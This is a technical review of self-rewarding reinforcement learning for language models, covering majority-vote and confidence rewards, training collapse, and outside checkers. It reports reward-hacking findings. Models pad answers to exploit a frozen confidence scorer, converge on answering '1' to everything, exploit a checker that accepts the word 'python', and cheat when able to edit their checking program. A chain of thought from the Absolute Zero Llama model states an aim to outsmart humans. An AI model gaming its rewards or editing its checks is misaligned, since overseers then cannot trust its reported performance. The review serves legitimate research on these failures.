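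Zuo and colleagues observed gains of this kind. After Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B trained on AMC, its average single-answer accuracy was more than 20 points above the original model's maj@16. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also beat its original maj@64 on every benchmark tested, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose almost as fast as in a run that used the correct answers as labels.

To test for overfitting, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one benchmark at a time and tested it on the others, where it also improved substantially. This is evidence that the model had not simply memorised answers, but the benchmarks mostly covered similar competition mathematics. A model that had only learned to finish its answers would also do better on all of them.

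### Confidence as a reward

Agreement rewards need a final result that a program can extract and compare, which a computer program or an essay doesn't have. A confidence reward needs only the probabilities the model assigned while writing. Three versions are common:

$$r_{\text{self-certainty}} = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(U\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)$$

$$r_{\text{token entropy}} = -\sum_{t} H\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)$$

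$$r_{\text{sequence}} = \sum_{t}\log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}) = \log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer, and $y_{<t}$ is the text before token $t$. $U$ is the uniform distribution over the vocabulary. $H$ is entropy, $-\sum_j p_j\log p_j$, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. The first two rewards depend on the whole distribution at each step, and the third only on the tokens the program picked. With a vocabulary of four tokens, one step of an answer would score as follows.

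| Token probabilities | Self-certainty | Negative entropy | Log-probability of the top token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0 | −1.39 | −1.39 |
| 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.43 | −0.94 | −0.36 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 2.08 | −0.17 | −0.03 |

Negative entropy and log-probability can't rise above zero, but self-certainty keeps growing as the model assigns less probability to unlikely tokens. The first two are summed over tokens, so each extra token can only lower them, whereas self-certainty is an average and doesn't penalise a long answer.

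In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) use self-certainty as the only reward in their method, Intuitor. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 MATH problems, separate from the test questions, and compared Intuitor with GRPO using ground-truth rewards and GRPO using agreement rewards. LiveCodeBench tests whether a model can write programs, CRUXEval tests whether it can predict a program's output, and MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions in many subjects. The figures are percentages.

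| Reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 | 37.7 |
| Ground truth | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 | 40.3 |
| Agreement | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 | 39.8 |
| Self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 | 37.9 |

Rewarding agreement worked as well as rewarding known answers on MATH-500, even though the model had not trained on the test questions. This result is better evidence for the agreement reward than TTRL's own scores. Rewarding self-certainty scored two to three points lower in mathematics but much higher on code. Zhao and colleagues suggest that self-certainty transfers better because it rewards all the reasoning that leads to an answer, not only the result.

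The gains in mathematics came within the first ten updates. With self-certainty, accuracy had by then reached 81.1% on GSM8K and 61.8% on MATH, slightly higher than at the end of training. Ten updates are unlikely to teach much new mathematics, so the model was probably making better use of what it already knew. The smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B is a clearer case. It scored 0.2% on GSM8K before training, because it answered chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense, and 71.1% afterwards. *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning* used one unlabelled question and about ten updates, and still reports substantial gains in mathematics, logic and coding. The researchers had pretrained the model themselves on decontaminated data.

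In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 7-billion-parameter models with the entropy and sequence rewards. Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025) also used entropy in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*. On most mathematics and coding tests, Agarwal and colleagues' models matched models trained by reinforcement learning on 60,000 labelled examples, though the team used a validation set to decide when to stop training. The gains were smaller on Llama 3.1 8B, and there were none on a task about individual people's values, where a confident answer is not much more likely to be right.

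The result also depends on which copy of the model computes the confidence. When Zhao and colleagues used a frozen copy of the original model, the model in training learned after about 100 updates to exploit the reward by adding an easy, already solved problem to the end of its answer. This raised the average confidence while accuracy collapsed. It did not happen when the current model computed the confidence.

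Agreement can also serve as a reward without requiring final answers to match exactly. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* groups answers by meaning and rewards those in the larger groups. Without labels, the method raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 32.1% to 50.1%.

### One copy sets the questions

TTRL and Intuitor still need a supply of questions. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, have the model write those too. They start with two copies of one model, a Challenger that writes mathematics problems and a Solver that answers them, and train them in turn. The Solver answers each new problem ten times. If $\hat p$ is the share of answers that match the most common one, the Challenger's reward is

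$$1 - 2\,\big|\hat p - \tfrac12\big|,$$

minus a penalty for writing near-copies of the same problem. The reward is highest when half of the answers agree, and zero when all of them do. The Challenger then writes 8,000 problems, and a filter keeps those on which three to seven of the ten answers agree. GRPO trains the Solver on these with an agreement reward.

This favours problems of useful difficulty, but also problems with unreliable labels. The Challenger would receive the full reward of 1 for the cookie problem, because five answers in ten agree, and the Solver would then train on the wrong answer.

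The method still improved the average scores of all four models tested on seven mathematics benchmarks. OctoThinker is a family of models built on Llama.

| Model | Before | Questions from an untrained Challenger | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 42.6 | 45.0 | 49.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.6 | 52.1 | 53.7 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 26.6 | 27.5 | 29.3 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 36.4 | 37.0 | 38.5 |

About two thirds of the gain for Qwen3-8B came without training the Challenger. Average scores on three tests of general reasoning also rose, from 26.3 to 31.2 for Qwen3-4B and from 32.0 to 34.5 for Qwen3-8B. Performance peaked after one round for a 0.6-billion-parameter model and after three rounds for the 4-billion-parameter model.

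### When the right answer is in the minority

Agreement rewards do the most harm when the model keeps making the same mistake. In *TRUER*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a case where 18 of 32 answers share a wrong result, 10 are right and 4 contain other errors. A majority vote rewards only the 18, so each update makes that mistake more common and the right answer harder to recover.

Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, followed individual problems through TTRL training. Across three models and two benchmarks, 0.7% of problems went from unsolved to solved, while 21.6% were problems that the model could solve at first but got worse at. These figures somewhat understate TTRL's benefit, because they leave out problems that the model had solved occasionally and came to solve reliably.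 The damage depended heavily on the model, affecting 53.8% of MATH-500 problems for Llama-3.2-3B but only 0.8% for Qwen3-4B. Among the problems that the Llama model ended up getting wrong or doing worse on, the right answer won about 58% of the votes at first but almost none by the last third of training.

More samples don't solve this, just as they wouldn't help on the cookie problem. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a question with two possible answers. If the model gives the right one with probability $\tfrac12-\gamma$, a vote over $m$ samples is wrong with probability at least

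$$1 - e^{-2m\gamma^2}.$$

If a model is right 40% of the time on a question with two possible answers, the probability that its majority answer is wrong is at least 73% with 65 samples and over 99% with 255. The model's own samples generally can't reveal the error, because a large majority looks the same whether its answer is right or wrong.

Several methods from 2026 therefore use information beyond a simple vote count. TTRL-Guard, from Lin and colleagues, tracks how often the winning answer changes. While the winner is still changing, the method shrinks the main reward and gives a small one to any losing answer with at least a quarter of the votes. Once a disputed vote has settled, it skips some of the updates on that question. SCOPE, introduced in *Beyond Majority Voting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), weights votes by the model's confidence in its reasoning steps. It also divides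 the answers into subgroups that vote separately, so more than one answer can earn a reward. CoVerRL trains the model to check answers as well as produce them. Lin and colleagues compared all of these methods on the same four mathematics benchmarks. The figures are average pass@1, in percent.

| Model | Before | TTRL | CoVerRL | SCOPE | TTRL-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 17.3 | 24.1 | 27.6 | 29.6 | 29.2 |
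| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.3 | 42.3 | 43.3 | 42.0 | 45.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 19.3 | 57.6 | 58.0 | 59.5 | 59.7 |

The best method in each row beats TTRL by between two and six points, and the weakest model benefits most.

Mehrish and Vascon's method, CoRE, also compares the reasoning behind the answers. Suppose $n$ right answers compete with a larger group of $m$ answers that share a wrong result. The right answers win if

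$$c_{\text{right}} > \frac{m-1}{n-1}\,c_{\text{wrong}},$$

where $c$ measures how closely the answers in a group resemble each other. On the cookie problem, with four right answers against five wrong ones, the right group has to be 1.33 times as coherent. With 8 against 24 the factor is 3.3, which similarity alone is unlikely to reach, so the method also gives more weight to answers written with higher confidence. Over 42 combinations of model and benchmark, CoRE improved accuracy by 21.7 points on average, against 20.4 for TTRL.

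In another paper with the main title *Beyond Majority Voting*, Wu, Tan and colleagues ignore the number of votes when choosing the label. They shorten one solution for each distinct answer and ask the model which solution is most plausible. This raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 29.1% to 55.8%, beating TTRL by 9.1 points, or about three problems.

All of these methods rely on the model's own confidence, reasoning or judgment, which may contain the same mistake as the majority. Shen and colleagues instead train a separate checker on questions with known answers, giving extra weight to incorrect majority answers and correct minority answers, and then freeze it. During TTRL on other questions, the checker examines the most common answer and, if it rejects that, the second most common. If it rejects both, no answer gets a reward. On a set of AMC problems, Qwen3-1.7B reached 56.1% with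 ordinary TTRL, 57.1% with a checker of its own size and 59.4% with a 4-billion-parameter checker. The larger checker closed 38.5% of the gap between ordinary TTRL and training on the correct answers.

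## Why does self-rewarding training help, and why does it stop?

A model that trains only on its own scores gets no new information about the world, a limit that *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) connects to the data-processing inequality from information theory. Yet an agreement reward improved Qwen2.5-3B on MATH-500 as much as a reward based on known answers did. Huang and colleagues suggest that self-training helps because models have knowledge they rarely reach when they write a single answer, and training makes it easier to reach.

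### The gap between answering and checking

Checking an answer can be much easier than finding one. One multiplication confirms that 8,633 = 89 × 97, but finding the two factors takes a search. Similarly, a program can quickly compute the probability a language model gives to a finished answer, but no known method efficiently finds the most probable answer in every case.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turn this idea into a measurement. Their generation-verification gap is the accuracy of a model's answers after its own scores have reweighted them, minus the accuracy before:

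$$\text{gap}(f) = J\big(f[w]\big) - J(f).$$

Here $J$ is accuracy, $f$ is the model, and $f[w]$ is the model with its answers given new weights $w$ based on its own scores. Suppose a model gets four of ten answers right, then checks all ten and accepts three right answers and two wrong ones. Accuracy is 0.6 among the accepted answers and 0.4 among all ten, so the gap is 0.2. If the model had accepted two right answers and three wrong ones, the gap would be zero, and training on the accepted answers would not help.

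An agreement reward accepts answers that match the majority vote, so the average gap is maj@n minus pass@1. This gap is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 on the apple problem and 0 − 0.4 = −0.4 on the cookie problem. Agreement training should therefore help when most of a model's questions are like the apple problem, where the majority vote is correct.

Besides a positive gap, self-rewarding training needs varied answers to choose between and a training step that reproduces the improved mix of answers. Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers per question from Qwen, Llama and Yi models on GSM8K and MATH. The smallest models and Llama 2 7B had no positive gap under nearly all methods of checking, even though they solved some of the problems. When models wrote a justification before each score, the gap, measured as a share of the room left for improvement, grew with pretraining compute. Most models had no useful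 gap when retrieving facts.

When Song and colleagues repeated the cycle of checking and training, the gap between what the model could recognise and what it usually wrote shrank to zero within a few rounds, at a rate that didn't depend on the model's size. The gains stop partly because training closes this gap. The answers also became less varied.

### Sharpening

Huang and colleagues describe this process as sharpening. In their definition, a sharpened model $\hat\pi$ approximately gives the answer that the original model scores highest:

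$$\hat\pi(x) \approx \arg\max_y\, r_{\text{self}}(y\mid x;\pi_{\text{base}}).$$

The simplest self-reward is the log-probability of the whole answer. Under the KL-penalised objective, the best model then gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)^{1+1/\beta}$. With $\beta=1$ this squares every probability and rescales the results, so an answer twice as likely as another becomes four times as likely. The effect resembles lowering the temperature, but it applies to whole answers instead of single tokens.

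To test whether more probable answers are also better, Huang and colleagues sampled 50 answers per question and kept the most probable one. Across seven models and six tasks, this often beat greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step and can miss the most probable whole answer. They then trained some of the models on the selected answers, which also improved accuracy and removed the need to sample 50 answers to every new question.

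### What one update does

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out what the agreement reward does to a single question. They treat each update as a new KL-penalised problem with the current model as the reference. The solution, as in the derivation of DPO, multiplies each answer's probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales. That factor is $e^{1/\beta}$ for an answer that matches the vote and 1 for any other. If $p$ is the total probability of the majority answer, the weights add up to $pe^{1/\beta}+1-p$, and dividing by this total gives

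$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}.$$

In other words, each update multiplies the odds $p/(1-p)$ by $e^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta=1$, the apple and cookie problems develop as follows.

| | Start | Update 1 | Update 2 | Update 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apples: majority answer, 9 (right) | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Cookies: majority answer, 3 (wrong) | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
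| Cookies: minority answer, 6 (right) | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

The formula doesn't depend on whether the majority answer is right, so a wrong answer that started at 0.40 and won the vote would follow the same path as the answer 9.

The values of $\beta$ used in practice can be much smaller. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) used 0.001. With that value, one full update would make almost any majority answer practically certain. Training takes hundreds of steps because each gradient step makes only a small part of the full update.

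### Does the majority answer always take over?

He and colleagues also prove a convergence theorem. Under its assumptions, $p$ approaches 1 geometrically, with the remaining error, $1-p$, shrinking at the rate $e^{-1/\beta}$, so the model ends up giving only the answer that won the first vote. The theorem, as stated in the main text, assumes that the majority answer never changes and that $p$ rises at every update.

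Those two assumptions are not enough. The sequence 0.40, 0.45, 0.475, 0.4875, and so on, rises forever without passing 0.5. The proof in the appendix uses a stronger assumption, that each update covers at least a fixed fraction $\eta$ of the distance to the full update. Then $p$ does approach 1. But if every update covers exactly that fraction, the error near the end shrinks by a factor of about

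$$1-\eta\,(1-e^{-1/\beta})$$

per update, which equals the stated rate only when $\eta = 1$. With $\beta=1$ and $\eta=0.01$, halving the error takes about 110 updates. A full update would more than halve it at once.

The researchers checked the assumptions by training on four MATH-500 problems, one at a time, with 1,024 samples per update. The majority answer never changed, and its probability rose from 7–15% to at least 98.5% after 50 steps. This is good evidence that the assumptions hold for a model trained on one problem, but ordinary runs use far fewer samples and thousands of problems, and the majority answer can change. TTRL's gains beyond the starting model's majority vote depend on such changes.

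The theorem also implies that accuracy should level off at the accuracy of the first vote, so it does not explain why accuracy can rise above that level or fall almost to zero. Both can happen because the model uses the same parameters for all questions, so an update for one question changes its answers to others.

### Why wrong votes do little harm at first

In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) argue that analyzing each question separately misses most of what happens in training. With 64 or more questions in a batch, a question's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to it, and the rest came from the other questions. A wrong vote therefore has little effect on the model's answers to its own question, and the errors from many wrong votes cancel out unless they push the model in the same direction.

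To test this, they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and compared the update from each reward with the update from ground-truth rewards on the same answers. In the table, 1 means the expected updates point in the same direction and −1 means they point in opposite directions. Estimates can slightly exceed 1 because of sampling noise.

| Reward | Wrong rewards | Direction compared with ground truth |
|---|---|---|
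| Agreement | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Ground truth, about 20% flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| Ground truth, same share flipped according to answer length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| Self-certainty | not applicable | 0.90 |

On all five models tested, the agreement update pointed in the same direction as the ground-truth update, within the margin of error. Random errors left the direction unchanged, but the same number of errors with a common pattern ruined it. Self-certainty does worse than agreement because it favours confident answers on every question.

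This also explains how a vote can improve. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with agreement rewards and tested it on the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500, which were not in the training set. Before training, the majority answer was wrong on 66 of them. After 20 training steps, it was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce.

Even so, maj@64 on all of MATH-500 rose from 74.7% to only 77.2% with agreement rewards, compared with 84.5% with ground-truth rewards. The small errors in each update also accumulated slightly faster than purely random errors would. The runs were too short to show what happens over hundreds of training steps.

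### The rise and the collapse

He et al. ran that longer experiment. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 competition mathematics problems, and tested it on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC. At first, training with the agreement reward matched or beat training with the ground-truth reward on all three tests. Later, the share of answers agreeing with the vote kept rising while accuracy fell.

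The researchers tested five self-given rewards with different temperatures, batch sizes, KL penalties and numbers of samples to find out whether bad settings were to blame. Nearly every setting eventually made the model worse. The most stable combination lasted about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

The rewards failed in different ways. Agreement and self-certainty declined slowly and did not collapse within one pass. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer made answers too short, because every extra token multiplies the total by a number below 1. Token entropy and log-probability made answers too long. He and colleagues averaged these over the answer, so the model could raise its score by adding repetitive, highly predictable text.

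Shafayat and colleagues saw a similar rise and fall with SRT, which uses the agreement reward, on the larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B. When they trained on MATH or on AIME problems from earlier years, SRT's best accuracy on held-out competitions essentially matched that of ground-truth training. When they trained on DAPO, SRT initially improved about as fast as ground-truth training, but it peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at 75% of ground-truth training's final accuracy. Accuracy then fell sharply as the reward and the KL divergence from the original model jumped. Training with ground-truth rewards continued to improve past this point, so the self-given reward caused the fall, not simply the length of training.

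After the collapse, the model wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question. This earned the maximum reward because when all 32 samples give the same answer, they all agree with the vote, whatever the question was.

### How one answer spreads to every question

In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 7,500 MATH problems with an agreement reward, and the model ended up answering 1 to nearly everything. Over the last 50 steps, the average training reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996 while accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, which is about the share of problems whose correct answer is 1.

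Wilson and colleagues' explanation uses a simplified model in which each possible answer has a bias, a number that makes it more or less likely on every question. When the answer 1 wins the vote on one question, the update raises its bias. It then becomes slightly more likely on every question and wins more votes, which raises its bias again. In their account, the errors now lean in the same direction and no longer cancel.

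GRPO makes this hard to reverse. *JURY-RL* shows that under majority voting, as agreement grows, the push towards the majority answer weakens but the penalty for any other answer becomes very large. If 31 of 32 samples agree, GRPO gives each of them an advantage of about +0.18 and the remaining sample about −5.57, even if that sample is right. Once all 32 agree, training on the question no longer changes the model.

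A KL penalty gives little protection because it adds up changes over all the tokens, and making answers agree can require changing only the last few tokens of a long solution, which adds little to the total. Ye and colleagues therefore kept the reward but stopped the update from acting directly on the tokens of the final answer. They also gave partial credit to less common answers and used extra comparisons to estimate the rewards. Average accuracies over nine benchmarks follow, using the best checkpoint for each method that collapsed.

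| Model | Agreement | Ye and colleagues' method | Ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 32.6% | 35.2% | 35.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 30.9% | 31.2% | 31.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.4% | 43.3% | 43.9% |

The method did not collapse in these runs. In principle, a model could still learn to write reasoning that always leads to the same answer, but that would require changing many more tokens.

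### Why small sets of questions are safer

He and colleagues trained the same model for 600 steps on sets of 32 to 16,384 questions. The model collapsed with 512 or more questions, but not with 32 or 128. They suggest that a small set changes the model only locally. After 600 steps on 32 questions, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.057, about half the figure for 512 questions.

Shafayat and colleagues offer a simpler explanation for what happens when a model trains on the 30 questions of AIME 2024. The model soon gives the same answer every time it sees a given question, so the reward no longer produces updates. In a large set, the samples keep disagreeing on some questions, and the model can eventually raise its reward on all of them by giving the same answer to every question. The two explanations are compatible, since a model that stops updating also stops drifting. They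 help explain why TTRL can make many passes over a small test set without collapsing.

Training on a small set can be safe even when the labels are wrong. He et al. picked 32 questions on which the original model's majority answer was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. After 100 training steps, every label was wrong, yet accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC had improved. The model can't have learned correct answers from those labels, but it may have learned more general habits, such as finishing its solutions.

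Training on single problems shows this in more detail. He and colleagues trained a separate copy of the model on each of 25 MATH-500 problems, with log-probability as the reward. The answer from greedy decoding changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model only became more confident in the answer it already gave. But when they trained the model on six problems where the highest-scoring sample was usually wrong, it learned to solve two problems it had not trained on. Those two were favourable test cases, since the model had also corrected itself on them when it trained on them directly.

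### Stopping before the collapse

The most direct remedy is to stop training before accuracy falls. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of DAPO, about 170 questions with known answers, and stopped when accuracy on them peaked. Accuracy on the other test sets peaked at nearly the same step, so any of them would have worked for deciding when to stop. This method still requires a small number of labels.

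Another remedy is to take the labels from a fixed copy of the original model, so that they cannot drift towards one answer. In SRT, this made training much more stable and left accuracy about the same. But Wilson and colleagues found that on Qwen3-4B-Base, labels from the original model reproduced much less of the update that ground-truth labels would give than fresh votes did, even though they were nearly as accurate.

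Shafayat and colleagues also trained on the easiest third of DAPO. They could select these questions without labels by choosing those with the largest majorities. Training continued for three passes without reward hacking and reached about the same accuracy as ground-truth training on the full set. The majority vote is most likely to be right on easy questions, but the model also has less to learn from them.

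### What the time to collapse reveals

Models differ greatly in how long their self-assigned rewards stay accurate. On DAPO-17k, the proportion of correct rewards fell to almost zero by step 40 for Llama-3.1-8B and by step 200 for Qwen2.5-1.5B. It stayed above 80% for another 1.5B Qwen model that had already trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1.

He et al. propose using the time to collapse as a test of which models are worth training with ordinary reinforcement learning. They measure it as the step at which fewer than 1% of rewards are correct. Across seven models from three families, those that collapsed later gained more from training with ground-truth rewards. The time to collapse predicted these gains at least as well as the difference between pass@256 and pass@1, and measuring it took 5.6 times fewer tokens than full training.

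The evidence is weaker than the correlation suggests. With the fastest settings, three models collapsed after 14 to 22 steps and four after 112 to 195, so much of the correlation may reflect a difference between two groups. The test also needs labels, although He and colleagues describe it as needing none. The training doesn't use them, but checking whether a reward is correct requires the true answer.

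### A similar fall with an outside reward

Accuracy can also fall when the reward comes from outside the model being trained. When Ye and colleagues replaced the agreement reward with three separate reward models that score reasoning steps, accuracy fell from about 53% to between 0% and 2.2% within 40 training steps. Those reward models are neural networks, which a model in training can learn to exploit.

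Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, used a reward that is harder to exploit, with a program grading the model's code as right or wrong. In one long run, the pass@1 of Qwen2.5-7B on competitive programming rose from 25% to 81% in 50 steps and then fell to nearly zero by step 200. The reward fell along with accuracy, so the model had not found a way to cheat, and this is not collapse in the sense used so far. Lin interprets the fall as a sign that continued training narrowed the model to a few brittle patterns and overwrote more general programming skills.

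Lin then ran chains of ten training campaigns. Each campaign lasted 20 steps and started from the model that the previous one had produced. The figures are the 7-billion-parameter model's average pass@1 at the end of the chain.

| Method | Runs | Final pass@1 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic policy gradient | not given here | 11.8% | not given here |
| Basic policy gradient with early stopping | 3 | 22.2% | 14.1–28.0% |
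| GRPO | 5 | 20.7% | 15.7–25.1% |

With early stopping, each campaign started from the best checkpoint of the previous one. GRPO without early stopping did almost as well, but its accuracy still fell about 17 points from its peak by the end of a typical campaign. Adding early stopping to GRPO helped in two of three runs, but the third ended with a sudden drop in accuracy. An outside reward removes the incentive to agree on a wrong answer, but it does not by itself make long training stable.

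### A guarantee of confidence

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*. They prove that repeated self-rewarding can succeed even from a poor starting model, and present this as an explanation of Yuan and colleagues' results. But the reward in their proof is the model's own log-probability, $\log\pi_t(y\mid x)$, not a score written by a judge.

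Their main theorem concerns $y_T^*$, the response that the final model itself considers most likely after $T$ rounds. With high probability, and ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, it gives

$$\Pr_x\big[\pi_T(y_T^*\mid x)\le 1-\delta\big] \;\lesssim\; \frac{A+B_T}{\gamma\,\delta\,n^{1/2}}, \qquad A = c^{-1/2}, \qquad B_T = \kappa_0^{1/2}\,\big(1+(nc)^{1/2}\big)^{-(T-1)/2}.$$

The left side is the share of prompts on which the final model gives its most likely response a probability of $1-\delta$ or less. On the right, $n$ is the number of training examples per round, and $\kappa_0$ is the average of one divided by the probability that the starting model gives its own most likely response. A high $\kappa_0$ means the starting model is not confident. The effect of $\kappa_0$, $B_T$, shrinks exponentially with more rounds. The constant $c$ is the lowest probability that the model gives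 its most likely response on any prompt in any round, and $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the most likely and second most likely responses. The theorem assumes that $c$ and $\gamma$ are above zero throughout.

The bound is less useful than the exponential term suggests. Since $c$ covers every round, including the start, $\kappa_0$ can't be larger than $1/c$. The shrinking term $B_T$ is therefore never larger than the constant term $A$, so further rounds can cut the bound by at most half. The constant $c$ can also be tiny. If the model's most likely response has 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.95, the whole response has a probability of about 0.000035.

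More importantly, the theorem guarantees only that the model becomes confident, not that its answers are correct. A model that answers 1 to every question with near certainty would satisfy it. Fu and colleagues and He and colleagues describe much the same shift towards certainty, which improves accuracy only while the model's most likely answers tend to be right. He and colleagues exclude judge-based rewards from their analysis, so neither theorem applies directly to Yuan and colleagues' training loop.

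## What changes when an outside check is added?

Agreement and confidence rewards eventually fail because the model being trained also produces the standard it is scored against. He et al. argue that a model could keep learning from its own practice if the reward came from outside the model. The reward could come from a program that runs code, or from a proof assistant, which is software that checks every step of a formally written proof.

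Updating the model can change which answers earn an agreement reward, but it can't change the outside checking program. A model that answers 1 to every question can earn the full agreement reward, whereas a reliable outside check would reward it only when the correct answer is 1.

### A model that invents its own coding tasks

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, have one model write coding tasks and solve them, while Python checks the answers. Each task involves a program, an input and an output. Suppose the program adds up the digits of a number, so that the input 482 gives 14. The model can practise on this in three ways:

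- Deduction: given the program and 482, predict the output.
- Abduction: given the program and 14, find an input that produces it. Any such input counts, so 59 is as good as 482.
- Induction: given a description and some pairs of inputs and outputs, write the program. Python then tests it on pairs the model has not seen.

The process starts from a single program that returns its input unchanged. The model sees a few earlier tasks and proposes a different one. Python runs the proposed program and records the output as the correct answer. It rejects programs that crash, use forbidden packages or give different outputs on two runs. The model then tries to solve the accepted tasks and earns 1 for each correct answer. It also earns a reward for the tasks it proposed:

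$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1,\\ 1 - s & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $s$ is the share of attempts that succeed. A task solved in one of eight attempts earns 0.875, and one solved in seven of eight earns 0.125.

R-Zero also rewarded a model for writing difficult questions, but it took the answers from a majority vote, which is often wrong on such questions. In Absolute Zero, the model writes the practice tasks, but the correct answer is whatever the program returns when Python runs it, however hard the task is. The model's opinion does not affect the reward, so this is not self-rewarding training.

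The table shows the researchers' own results, in percent. The overall score is the mean of two averages, one across three coding benchmarks and one across six mathematics benchmarks.

| Starting model | Code | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.0 → 55.2 | 27.5 → 38.4 | 39.8 → 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Coder | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 | 35.0 → 40.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 | 40.2 → 50.4 |
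| Qwen2.5-14B-Coder | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 | 40.1 → 53.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 | 16.0 → 19.2 |

Every model except Llama gained at least twice as much in mathematics as in code, although all the practice tasks were about code. The 7B Coder model's 50.4 beat the best earlier model in the comparison, Open-Reasoner-Zero, which scored 48.6 after training on 57,000 curated examples. But Open-Reasoner-Zero started from the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B, and Absolute Zero reached only 46.8 from there. On Llama 3.1 8B, a method that used curated mathematics questions did slightly better than Absolute Zero, scoring 20.5 against 19.2. The self-written tasks were therefore a good substitute for curated ones, but not clearly better.

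Most of the benefit came from practising on checked tasks. When Zhao, Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to solve tasks but not to propose them, it still scored 45.4, which kept 5.6 of the 7.0 points gained with full training. Practice on deduction tasks alone gave 43.3, so having a variety of task types mattered more than training the proposer. On tasks similar to the training ones, the 7B and 14B models were still improving after 200 steps, while the 3B model levelled off.

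### What a fixed check still misses

A check that never changes can still be wrong from the start. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of such errors. Let $\rho^+$ be the share of wrong answers that a checker accepts and $\rho^-$ the share of right answers that it rejects. If the errors are otherwise random, a right answer earns more than a wrong one by an average of

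$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-.$$

With $\rho^+ = 0.2$ and $\rho^- = 0.1$, $J$ is 0.7, so the model still learns in the right direction, but from a weaker signal. Models can tolerate a lot of random error. In one experiment in the review, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, which makes $J$ 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards.

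Errors that the model can learn to trigger do far more damage. When researchers made a checker accept wrong answers containing the word "python", accuracy after training was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with an accurate checker.

Tests for code often have gaps. An automated attacker found repairs that were known to be wrong but passed the tests on 28.5% of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. Gaps like these don't always spoil training. In another study, weak tests inflated the training reward but did not change accuracy on separate problems. The danger is greater when the model can edit the checking program. One small model with this access ended up cheating in 99.9% of its attempts and solved 1.2% of the problems.

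A proof assistant guarantees that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the intended problem. An audit of five collections of formal problems found some statements that were trivially true and others that nobody could prove.

Checking only the final answer also leaves the reasoning unexamined. The Llama model trained with Absolute Zero generated a chain of thought in which the stated aim was "to outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao, Wu and colleagues call this an "uh-oh moment" and conclude that such training still needs human oversight.

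### Learning to check written proofs

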